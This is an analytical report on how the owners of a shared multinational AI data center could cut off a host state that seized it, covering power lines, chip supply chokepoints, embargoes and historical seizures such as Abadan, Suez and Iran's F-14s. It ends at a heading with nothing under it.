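Cooling equipment gives the owners less leverage than turbines or transformers. A cluster overheats within minutes if the pumps stop, but many regional companies make pumps, pipes and chillers. The host also normally controls the water. The Modern War Institute reports that some large data centers use up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day. Water could therefore run short in a dry country, but foreigners usually couldn't cause the shortage.

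### Russia's foreign turbines after their makers left

Russia had more than 100 foreign gas turbines in its power stations when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to bne IntelliNews. GE serviced its own turbines until June 19, 2023, then stopped because of wider American sanctions. It also shut down the system for monitoring them remotely. Interfax's *GE stops servicing gas turbines in Russia* (2023) put the capacity of the affected turbines at about 5 GW and reported that the largest models were the most exposed.

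Unipro, a power company that the Russian state had taken over from its German owner two months earlier, ran some of those large models. Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023* reports that the company set up its own repair center and had Russian factories copy parts it used to import. By the end of 2023, Unipro's specialists had inspected the turbines at one station themselves and extended their operation until the next full inspection.

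Other owners seem to have coped too. In 2022 the government allowed them to hold foreign turbines in reserve to reduce wear, in return for lower payments. The scheme lapsed in January 2025, and the head of the grid operator said there had been little demand to extend it, according to Interfax's *Mechanism to preserve resources of foreign power turbines not extended* (2025). The leading Russian service company maintained 34 large turbines in Russia and Belarus by early 2026, up from 31 in 2021, and carried out nine major inspections in 2025, according to www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* (2026). In June it agreed to service three big Siemens turbines at the Nyagan power station for another six years and supply new blades for all of them, www1.ru reported.

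Much of this evidence comes from companies and officials with an interest in claiming success. The national failure statistics look good but are inconclusive. In an interview with Энергетика и промышленность России (*Павел АЛЕКСЕЕВ*, 2025), a director of the grid operator said that failures at large power stations and on high-voltage lines had fallen by an average of 1.7 percent a year over nine years. Gas turbines produce only about 8 percent of Russia's electricity, so that average could easily hide a rise in failures among the foreign ones. The turbines were also fairly young. The energy ministry estimated that 13 of the country's 22 GW had not reached half their normal service life.

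There are signs of slower damage. The head of the grid operator's southern division has said that foreign units in Crimea and the neighbouring Krasnodar region need major overhauls that sanctions make impossible, and that they will be completely worn out by 2031. His remarks, carried by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, are quoted in *Sanctions are working*, a Ukrainian report from Euromaidan Press. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia has also cancelled or postponed upgrades at several power stations, partly because of the price of turbines. Russia may therefore miss out on planned capacity before it loses much of its existing capacity.

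Crimea's turbines also show that it is risky for owners to rely on a manufacturer's control of start-up software. Russia moved four Siemens turbines there in breach of European sanctions. Specialists told Reuters that it would be hard to activate the turbines and their software without Siemens or engineers connected to it, but in June 2018 Russia announced a successful first test of one, according to The Moscow Times (2018). By October, a unit was running continuously.

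By mid-2026, three years after GE withdrew, no general collapse was visible. Even the pessimistic date of 2031 is eight years after the withdrawal, and by then accelerators seized at the start would be far behind newer ones. (A Ukrainian strike on one of the Crimean plants in July 2026 may have done damage that takes two to five months to repair, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2026). The lack of Siemens parts could lengthen the repair but did not cause the damage.) A seizer with an on-site plant and domestic gas could reasonably expect the turbines to keep running for longer than it would want the chips.

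### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors can produce 5.7 GW, but they now produce nothing. In May 2024 the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reached an understanding with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, that all six should stay in cold shutdown. In that state the reactors are off, but their fuel still needs cooling, which takes electricity, water and staff.

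Before the war the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could draw on ten power lines, and it now has one. When that line failed on August 20, 2026, diesel generators powered the plant's cooling for 18 days, until Ukrainian technicians completed three days of repairs under a local ceasefire arranged by the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). On November 25 the plant lost outside power for the 28th time since the invasion. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that it had enough diesel to run two generators for more than ten days. A 1 GW cluster would need about 90 times as much power as the 11 megawatts the plant was using after the September repair.

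The water shortage began in June 2023, when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam downstream removed the plant's main source. The plant has since relied on 11 wells, which supply enough water only while the reactors are off, Nuclear Engineering International reported. By September 2025 the water level in the cooling pond had fallen to 13.4 metres, and the cooling systems need at least 12 metres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *IAEA reports "serious safety risks" at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2025). The plant's Russian managers plan to pump water from the river, starting with enough to run one reactor.

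The war destroyed most of the outside inputs that the seized Zaporizhzhia plant lost. Fighting repeatedly cut the power lines, the dam was destroyed in a combat zone, and a fire damaged one of the two cooling towers. The problems that a seizure might cause even in peacetime are shortages of qualified staff and poor maintenance. The IAEA has repeatedly raised both, but nothing shows that they alone would have stopped the reactors. Zaporizhzhia is therefore weak evidence of how fast a peaceful cut-off would work.

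Ukrainian technicians repaired the power line to the plant while Russia held it, rather than leaving the plant cut off, presumably because a cooling failure could contaminate their own country. An AI cluster is harmless without power, so its owners could cut it off with fewer misgivings. But a seizer may keep an asset even when it produces nothing. Russia has held the plant for more than four years, including more than two with every reactor shut down.

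### Bringing the power across a border

Owners could try to recreate Crimea's dependence on outside power by building the shared cluster near a border, supplying it entirely from another member's grid and forbidding any connection to the host's. After a seizure, that member could cut the cluster's power within minutes.

How long the cluster stayed off would depend on the host's preparations. A new high-voltage line can take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 36 months for a typical line between Indian states, not counting delays from land disputes. But the host could build a substation nearby, supposedly for a factory, and leave only the last few kilometres of line unfinished, which might reduce the delay to weeks. Inspectors could watch for such construction, which is hard to hide, but the treaty would have to let the owners object to a project that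 looks like ordinary industry.

The supply would also be less reliable, though how much less depends on the line. In Russia, power lines account for about 70 percent of outages in the high-voltage grid, compared with 19 percent for substation equipment, so relying on a long line with no local alternative is a weakness. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt AI data center earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a 1 GW cluster would lose about $2.7 million for every hour without power. If the line were down for 1 percent of the year (an invented figure), the owners would lose about $240 million, not counting the time to restart interrupted jobs.

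A second power line on a separate route would prevent most accidental outages, and the neighbour could still disconnect both lines. Backup generators would also help, but whoever seized the cluster could use the fuel the owners had stored for emergencies. A two-day supply would let them run the cluster for two days after the neighbour cut the power. The allowance on an expiring licence involves the same trade-off.

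Construction delays might cost more than outages. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late reduces its lifetime value by about $550 million, a larger loss than if its electricity price doubled. A border site is therefore practical mainly where a strong power line already exists. The host must also trust the neighbour, which could cut the power over an unrelated dispute, and the neighbour must be willing to cut it when the other owners want it to.

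A cross-border power line could be more useful combined with licences, because the cut would not have to last. Under Petrie's 2024 firmware design, a blackout of a few minutes would erase any permission the chips still held, unless backup power kept them on. If the host had no stored licences, the cluster would still not run when the host restored electricity from its own grid a month later.

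## Which hosts could be cut off, and by whom

Most states that might host a shared cluster could keep its power on, but few could replace its accelerators. A state that seizes the cluster is much more exposed to a cut-off if it buys every chip from abroad than if its own companies design them.

### Where the bottlenecks are

A few companies dominate each stage of accelerator production. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the AI chip market, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had about 83 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. TSMC manufactures most leading accelerators, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories use.

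| Stage | Main location | Who would suffer first from a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Any host that buys accelerators |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan | Chip designers, most of them American |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Chip designers, then their customers |
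| Rare-earth refining | China | Makers of electronics and many other goods |
| Huawei's accelerators | China | Hosts that have chosen Chinese chips |

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain when a position like this lets a state cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The state needs physical or legal control over the company or facility that everyone depends on, and domestic laws that let it order service to be cut off. One of their examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could use it to isolate a country, but only if they agreed. With the internet, the United States could obtain information from American companies but had no laws for shutting other countries out.

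For accelerators, the United States has both the companies and the export-control laws. Fishman sets a stricter test for a true chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must have a near monopoly, buyers must be unable to find a substitute quickly, and a refusal must hurt the target much more than the state that imposes it. Medical masks failed the second condition. The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China in early 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Nobody could replace American accelerators that quickly. Whether a refusal would hurt the target much more than the United States depends on the host.

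The effect of a refusal also depends on where in the supply chain it comes. ASML could stop a country from expanding its chip factories, but it has no direct leverage over a Gulf state that buys finished accelerators. If TSMC stopped making Nvidia's chips to punish that state, it would deprive Nvidia's other customers too. The government that regulates the seller of the finished chip, usually the United States, is best placed to cut off a single buyer.

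### A Gulf state

A Gulf host would be the easiest of the four to cut off. Under reported terms, the United Arab Emirates may buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025). About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips.

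The effect of a cut-off would depend on who runs the machines. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four Gulf partnerships. In one, Microsoft operates the cloud and AI systems inside data centers owned by G42. Their agreement includes financial penalties and arbitration in London, and Microsoft could also withdraw its control software and staff on the first day of a seizure. In another, HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans to buy Nvidia chips and run them itself, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Saudi Arabia could take full control of those machines by ignoring the export licence conditions, and a cut-off would then take effect only as the hardware wore out.

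American companies run much of the computing in other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected data on 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Richardson and colleagues argue that this kind of role gives a government some control over chips that have already left the country, because it can give orders to its own companies abroad. The investment shares are rough because no operator could be identified for 36 percent of the investment. The data also predate the 2025 Gulf deals.

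China could not easily replace the United States as the Gulf's supplier. Just Security cites reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made about 200,000 Huawei 910B accelerators in 2024 and would make about 400,000 Huawei accelerators in 2025, probably too few to meet China's own demand. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. Whoever seized a cluster in the Gulf might be able to get it repaired in Shenzhen but would struggle to buy a second one from China.

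The suppliers might not use their advantage. Gulf money helps finance American AI companies, and Chavez warns that this could reverse the dependence, because companies may defend the interests of a partner whose capital they need. A Gulf government threatened with a cut-off could freeze payments or withdraw investments. Revoking an export licence after a project has grown large would also be costly for the American companies that had built part of their business around it.

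### A European state

A European host would depend on the same American chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 percent, against 75 percent for the United States. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. A host that seized a cluster could take some spare chips from these sites, but doing so would weaken the country's other research and industry.

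The EU's single market makes it difficult to cut off one member state alone. If France seized a cluster, a French buyer could order servers through a company in Germany or Ireland, since goods move freely between member states. The suppliers would have to persuade the other members to police their trade with France, or restrict sales to the whole EU. The second option would punish 26 governments that had no part in the seizure and might be among the cluster's owners.

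The Netherlands would be a special case because of ASML. If it seized a cluster, it could respond to a chip embargo by stopping ASML from delivering or servicing lithography machines, which would eventually hurt chip production everywhere. But ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could retaliate, and both sides would have good reason to settle.

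### China

American export controls have already cut China off from most leading accelerators, so threatening to cut off its supply would now do less to deter it. Fishman argues that a state using economic pressure to deter should let the other side become dependent and keep the cut-off in reserve, while a state using it to weaken the other side should deny it the technology now. The United States has mostly taken the second approach with China.

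China's own production chain still lags. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. High-bandwidth memory is one obstacle. Restrictions on manufacturing equipment limit its Chinese suppliers, according to a summary of TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast*. Counterpoint Research reports that the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the general memory market from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026, but that market includes ordinary memory.

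A Chinese seizer could nevertheless maintain a foreign-built cluster better than most hosts could, because it has the repair trade in Shenzhen and an established smuggling network. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total.

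China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths. It earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, but Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 percent of the American supply of neodymium, one of these elements, would reduce US output by more than $600 billion. That figure is surprisingly large for one metal, but even a tenth of it would make the other owners hesitate to impose an embargo.

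### The United States

The United States, the largest host in Forethought's plan, would be the hardest to cut off. Its allies could withhold TSMC's chip fabrication, South Korean memory, and ASML's machines and technicians. This would first affect new clusters, as stocks of finished chips and parts ran down over some months. An American government could take over TSMC's advanced chip factory in Arizona, but the factory would still need foreign parts and expertise.

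The chips already in the United States would be an enormous stock of spares. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, including Google, owned 71 percent of that total at the end of 2025. Some of their machines are abroad, so I assume that half the world total, or 10 million H100-equivalents, is in the United States.

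If the government seized a cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents and could draw on all 10 million to keep it at full size, the supply would last until nine-tenths of them had failed. At IBM's average failure rate of 2 percent a month, that would take ln(10)/0.0202, or 114 months, about nine and a half years. At 5 percent a month, it would take about three years and nine months. These figures overestimate how long the supply would last, because they assume that the government could requisition every chip and that any type could replace any other. Google's TPUs do not fit into Nvidia servers, although whole jobs can sometimes move between the two after programmers rewrite the software. Still, the chips would be obsolete long before the spares ran out.

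Allies might instead hope that the United States would fall behind as everyone else added capacity. The amount of new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, and if that continued for long, total capacity would grow at about the same rate. If the United States had half of the total and received nothing more while everyone else's capacity doubled every nine months, its share would fall to a third in nine months and a fifth in 18. That would be a serious loss for a government that wanted to lead in AI.

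But the rest of the world could not continue at that pace without the United States. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American design software and manufacturing equipment, and most of their orders for accelerators come from American designers. If the United States withheld these in response to an embargo, production would slow for everyone, and the chips it already had would keep it in the lead. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, which would make them reluctant to start an embargo. An allied embargo could therefore hurt the United States over several years but probably would not stop it from using a seized cluster in the meantime.

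### Getting suppliers to act together

A government that controls an indispensable stage of production can cut off the supply of new accelerators by itself, but where several companies can supply the same thing, all of them have to refuse. If three memory makers each had an independent 90 percent chance of honouring an embargo, the chance that all three would honour it would be 73 percent. Governments can improve those odds by legally requiring companies to refuse, so that none has to give up sales voluntarily.

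An embargo on the Emirates could cost Nvidia as much as $26 billion a year in sales, based on 500,000 chips a year at the Chinese grey-market price for B200s of about $52,000 per GPU, though an ordinary buyer would pay less. Nvidia would lose little if chips were scarce, because it could sell them to someone else, but in a glut it would have unsold stock and shareholders asking when the embargo would end. A compensation fund agreed in advance would make suppliers less likely to lobby for an early settlement.

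An embargo also has to stop sales through middlemen. Keeping a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at full size would take 9,000 to 24,000 replacements a year at the lower failure rates used earlier. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers have brought many times that number into China. Its analysis of trade data found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A leaky embargo might therefore still prevent a seizor from building another large cluster, but it would probably let through enough chips to maintain the seized one.

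The United States has the strongest means of enforcement. Farrell and Newman note that when it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, even ones with no presence in the United States. If a company supplied a seized cluster, the United States could threaten to cut off its access to dollars, software or chips. No other owner could make an equally frightening threat, so enforcement would be much weaker if the United States itself seized the cluster.

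A cut-off also works better if it is fast. Fishman warns against raising economic pressure gradually, because the target starts looking for other suppliers as soon as the first restriction arrives. That is a reason for the owners of a shared cluster to agree in advance on rules that start a full cut-off automatically on the day of a seizure.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign investor loses bargaining power once its project is built. Before construction, a mining company can refuse to come, so the host offers low taxes and other favours. Afterwards the company can't move the mine, so the host can raise taxes, change the contract or take the mine, making the original bargain obsolete.

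A data center resembles a mine in this respect, but the investor still supplies inputs that it can withdraw. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz developed the economics of this in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations from Perfect Capital Mobility* (1984). A host that seizes foreign capital may also lose the foreign inputs, such as managers' skills, that made the capital productive. The host will leave the investor alone if its share of a working project is worth more than the whole project without those inputs. Owners can therefore protect themselves by retaining the ability to withdraw important inputs and by giving the host a large enough share.

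In a 2025 analysis, Just Security similarly argues that leverage in the Gulf deals may shift over several years. The United States could limit export licences if a Gulf state broke its promises. If the Gulf states decided that AI had become too important to leave in foreign hands, they could freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or "even try to seize control of the chips."

The Emirati numbers show how the incentive might change. Suppose deliveries reach 500,000 chips a year, with 400,000 for American companies and 100,000 for G42. The host would gain the American companies' chips already in the country by seizing them, but it would lose G42's future deliveries. The table shows how many years of those deliveries would match the computing power the host could seize. It ignores wear and assumes that the host could use everything it took.

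| When the seizure happens | If every year's delivery has the same computing power | If each year's delivery has twice the power of the last |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 4 years | 2 years |
| After 2 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| After 4 years | 16 years | 3 years |

If deliveries add the same computing power each year, the bargain becomes obsolete as Vernon described, because the stock a host could seize keeps growing while the yearly reward for restraint stays the same. If deliveries doubled in power each year, the host would always be better off within three years if it left the American chips alone. Actual deliveries under a fixed cap would probably fall between these two cases, since newer chips are faster but seldom twice as fast as the previous year's.

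The next generation of chips is thus the most important input that could be withheld, with spare parts a distant second. The threat of losing those chips deters only a host that looks several years ahead. Better chips later would matter much less to the host if progress in chips slowed, or if it believed that the next year would decide who led in AI. The owners could reduce the temptation to seize the cluster by delivering chips in smaller batches and keeping a larger share of the total elsewhere.

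### Coercion of hosts that have seized nothing

A host can reasonably object that suppliers that can punish it for a seizure can also punish it for a vote at the United Nations, a digital tax or a trade dispute. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states without their own frontier AI must either depend on foreign suppliers who can restrict service or adopt less AI and fall behind.

In June 2026, the European Commission presented a package of laws on technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the main worry is American law. Sanctions and export controls can force a company to stop serving a foreign customer regardless of their contract.

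Two cases illustrate the worry. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had chosen to disconnect him, then corrected its testimony after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to disconnect him or lose all service. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models because of a reported security flaw. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. The order, which the government later reversed, covered citizens of allied and rival countries alike.

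Both cases involved services that a company can switch off remotely. A European cluster of purchased servers would have kept running. But a host that reads about such cases has reason to prepare for a cut-off, and most of the preparations would also help it to seize a cluster:

- **Stockpiles.** Spare servers protect an honest host from an embargo and would keep a seized cluster at full size.
- **Domestic chips and second suppliers.** These reduce the damage that any one government can do, including damage meant to punish a seizure.
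- **Independent control of the software.** Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to suspend service. Google offers a version of its cloud that works without any outside connection. Either could remove the first-day shutdown that makes a cloud company's cluster hard to seize.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest would require a service to be located in the EU, and the highest would require a supply chain free of foreign interference. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work. Chavez doubts this would accomplish much, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips and software. Fishman describes a hedge that has gone further, the international payment system China began building after the United States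 sanctioned Russia in 2014. It now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is still much smaller than SWIFT but could expand in a crisis.

Fear of coercion also weakens deterrence directly, because a threat to cut off a seizer deters best when the host trusts that it will otherwise be supplied. If a host thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing its supply even if it behaves well (the figures here are invented), a seizure risks only the remaining 70 percent chance of keeping it. If the host puts the chance of loss at 90 percent, a seizure risks only 10 percent.

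### What a guarantee of supply could contain

The United States has already given one such assurance, promising the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they keep to agreed security terms. After a meeting in the spring of 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez points out that it is not a law, and a later administration could withdraw it, though with some damage to its reputation. Existing American rules allow the government to revoke an export licence without notice.

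Chavez proposes that trusted partners be cut off only for a short list of reasons, such as passing technology to banned users, evading sanctions or stealing model weights. The partner would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem, and systems that support essential services such as health care would keep running during a cut-off. He would test these rules in export agreements and later have Congress put them into law.

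A treaty for a shared cluster could add seizure to the list, but it would need to change two of the protections. A notice period would give the seizer time to import spares, so a seizure would have to trigger Chavez's emergency procedure instead. The seizer could also use the exemption for essential services to protect itself by moving hospital systems onto the cluster. The owners could avoid this by requiring the host to run such services elsewhere from the start.

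A physical reserve would be harder to revoke than a promise. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026) takes as a model the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries created after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members must hold emergency stocks and act together when supplies fail. The article also describes a 2025 agreement under which France would host a 1 GW data center for the Emirates. If two states hosted each other's machines, a government that seized its partner's cluster would expose its own to seizure.

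A 90-day reserve for a cluster of 12,500 servers that lost 2 percent a month would be about 725 servers. The owners could store these in a third member state, release them if one supplier imposed an embargo without the others' consent, and withhold them after a seizure. The state holding the reserve would need to be reasonably independent of both the host and the main supplier, and the owners would have to decide who may order a release, much as they would for licence keys. The reserve would protect an honest host's existing cluster for a few months, but the host would still have to trust the supplier for its next generation of chips.

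## What happened to other seized assets after a cut-off

No government is known to have seized a large AI cluster, but several have taken or kept other complex assets while outsiders withheld what those assets needed. The results vary widely. An Iranian refinery stopped within weeks, while the Suez Canal carried a heavy day's traffic just after most of its pilots left. Russia's outcome is closer to the canal's, since its foreign turbines were still running three years after GE withdrew.

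### The Abadan refinery, 1951

In the spring of 1951 Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, whose majority shareholder was the British government. The main asset was the refinery at Abadan, then the world's largest. Iran had a clear financial motive. In 1950 it earned £16 million from the company in royalties and taxes, while Britain collected £36 million in tax, according to *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me* (Jefroudi, 2017), a history of the industry's workers.

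Most predictions of what would follow concerned skilled staff. *Time* noted that no more than 30 of the company's 300 top officials were Iranians, and expected Iran to keep the existing wells going but to run the refinery at "patchwork efficiency". The CIA's *Current Outlook in Iran* reported that the British maintained in the negotiations that the refinery could operate only with British technicians, who would work only under British management.

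In 1951 the Abadan refinery stopped before the British technicians left. Iran told tanker captains to sign receipts in the name of its new national oil company. When they refused, the tankers sailed away empty, crude oil filled the storage tanks, and the refinery had to shut down its processes one after another, according to the Mossadegh Project's *115 Degrees in the Shade*, a news report from that summer. Jones (1951) reported in *Iran Refuses To Produce Oil At Home* that by July 19 there were plans to close the seventh of the refinery's ten distillation units. A July 31 dispatch from Tehran, reproduced in Papers Past's *Work Stops at Abadan*, announced that the refinery had closed. Time's *Iran* recounts that the last 322 of about 3,500 British oilmen left aboard a cruiser that autumn.

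Iran's oil output stayed low as long as the boycott lasted. It fell 96 percent, from 242 million barrels in 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952. The big American and British oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil and raised production in neighbouring countries to make up the loss, according to Shafiee's *Long-Distance Machineries of Oil* (2018). Iran looked for other customers, but the Soviet bloc had too few tankers, and small Western companies would have struggled to charter ships and break into established markets. Neither was likely to buy much, according to the U.S. State Department's November 1952 intelligence estimate, *Probable Developments in Iran Through 1953*.

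The technicians' departure did affect some products. In February 1953 Iran was producing practically no lubricants, according to the CIA's *The Iranian Petroleum Situation* (1953). An American oil company had agreed to send consultants to help run the lubricants plant, but British objections delayed them. It remains unclear how well Iranians could have run the whole refinery, because they had nowhere to send most of its products.

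Iran seems to have expected that the same tankers would keep coming and many of the same engineers would stay after nationalization. Its nationalization law promised existing customers the same quantities of oil at a reasonable international price, and it provided for sending students abroad so that Iranians could gradually replace the foreign experts. Jefroudi adds that Iran offered the British staff jobs in the new company, which they refused.

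The loss did not make Iran hand the refinery back. The industry had about 55,500 employees in 1953, almost as many as in 1949, although about 4,250 foreigners had left and much of the plant stood idle. According to the American estimate, the government had used up nearly all its spare gold and foreign currency by mid-1952 and was borrowing from the national bank to cover its deficit, but economic trouble alone would not bring it down in 1953. Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh's popularity rested largely on defying Britain, so he had a political reason to hold out.

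British and American intelligence services organized a coup that overthrew Mossadegh in August 1953. According to Persian sources cited in The Press' *Persian Oil Again* (1954), foreign oilmen who inspected Abadan early the next year found it in better condition than they had expected, although restarting it would cost £25 million. A consortium of Western companies began operating the refinery again on October 30, 1954. *Resource Imperialism and Resistance* (Biglari and Abdul Razak, 2023) reports that at the ceremony, Iran's finance minister credited the workers with having protected it from damage for three years. Abadan had lost very little of its capacity despite losing its output. Under the new agreement, Iran kept formal title to its oil and received half the net profits, but the Western companies controlled production and prices.

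Britain accepted its own losses partly to discourage other seizures. In a message published by The Mossadegh Project as *“A Serious Blow” To British Power*, Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain could build refineries elsewhere, but would have no foreign properties left within a few months if other countries came to believe that Britain would help make the seizure profitable. Egypt seized the Suez Canal five years after Abadan closed.

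### The Suez Canal, 1956

Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. The pilots, who guided each ship through 103 miles of narrow water, were the most important input that outsiders could withdraw. On a Friday night in September, 93 of them quit and left the country. Time's *Foreign News* reported that 65 pilots remained, of whom only 33 had much experience of the canal.

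The next day a convoy of 13 ships went south, and another of 29, the largest in months, went north and arrived on schedule. Time gave good reasons for caution: the weather had been perfect, the pilots were working for days without relief, and a single bad mistake could close the canal. Insurers raised their rates for the passage by 150 percent, and at least a dozen ships took the long route around Africa.

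Egypt soon found substitute pilots. It planned to put 60 more Egyptians to work after only a month's training, and 15 pilots came from the Soviet Union and four from Yugoslavia. The British Movietone newsreel *Canal Zone* (1956) showed the first Soviet recruits arriving within days of the walkout. The canal was still open six weeks later, when Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Egypt then sank ships in the channel, closing it until the following spring.

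British ships were using the Suez Canal again by June 1957. The transport minister told Parliament that he had not heard of Egypt rehiring any of the British pilots who had left, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates. In May 1958 the MP Emrys Hughes reminded the government of earlier claims that nobody could run the canal without British pilots, and asked why more ships were passing through than before the pilots left (Hansard, 1958). His question was hostile and doesn't establish how much traffic there was, but an EBSCO reference article on the nationalization also concludes that Egypt ran the canal successfully.

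Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had promised to keep traffic moving normally, so he evidently expected to cope. His opponents had overestimated how hard it would be to replace the canal's pilots, and the owners of a cluster could make the same mistake about their engineers. Egypt did earn less from the canal, because ships were still paying 60 percent of the tolls to the old company or into blocked accounts, and Britain and the United States had frozen Egyptian assets. But these measures did not reduce the canal's ability to carry ships.

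### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran legally bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s, so this case involves a cut-off without a seizure. After the 1979 revolution, the American technicians left, and sanctions prevented Iran from openly buying spare parts. StrategyPage mentions a rumour that the technicians sabotaged the aircraft and their missiles before leaving.

Iraq's invasion in September 1980 was the fleet's first serious test. Farzin Nadimi, a military analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2026), says the Iranians quickly made the F-14s fully operational without the Americans. They also brought back American-trained pilots, including some the new government had purged, and had them teach others. The revolutionary government had given little thought to keeping the aircraft flying until it needed them, but it had inherited large stocks of parts from the Shah.

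Smithsonian Magazine's *Persian Cats* reports that Iran at first tried to keep about 60 F-14s operational, but had only 40 working by 1984 and 25 by 1986. Counting from 1980, that is a decline of about 10 percent a year to 1984 and 21 percent a year over the next two years. These rates are close to the 9 to 22 percent of its accelerators that a cluster might lose in the first year without replacements. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, since the fighters were flying long combat patrols and Iraq shot some down. But combat and accidents can explain only part of the decline, because 68 of the 79 aircraft survived the war, according to The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019).

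Sources disagree about why the fleet shrank. Smithsonian Magazine blames intensive flying and a shortage of qualified mechanics, and rejects the common belief that Iran lacked parts. Nadimi says the Iranians used up their parts very quickly. The cause matters for a cluster because a host can train mechanics but can't make leading AI chips. Both accounts could be partly right, since poorly trained mechanics tend to replace parts they might have repaired.

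Iran kept some of its F-14s flying for decades by cannibalizing others, making parts at home and buying on the black market, according to Task & Purpose. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015) put the fleet at about 30, with at least 12 able to fly, and reported that Iran had just returned one to service after 14 years on the ground. The United States retired its last F-14 in 2006 and worked hard to stop parts from its old stocks reaching Iran. Israel reportedly struck F-14s at a Tehran airport in June 2025, and estimates of how many Iran could still use at the time ranged from a handful to about 25, according to 19FortyFive's *Iran Bought 80 F-14 Tomcats*.

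Iran used up its long-range Phoenix missiles, the F-14's most distinctive weapon, and could not buy more. The fighters could still fly patrols and use their radar without them, but a count of flyable aircraft overstates the fleet's remaining value, much as a count of working servers would overstate the value of a cluster whose network had failed.

Newer military aircraft depend on their suppliers more continuously than the F-14 does. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* discusses the F-35, which several American allies fly. It has no secret kill switch, but it relies on software updates and on streams of intelligence for mapping and targeting, and the United States could block both. Like the F-35, a cluster of a cloud company's own chips depends more continuously on its supplier than purchased Nvidia servers do, which resemble the F-14.

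### Foreign airliners in Russia after 2022

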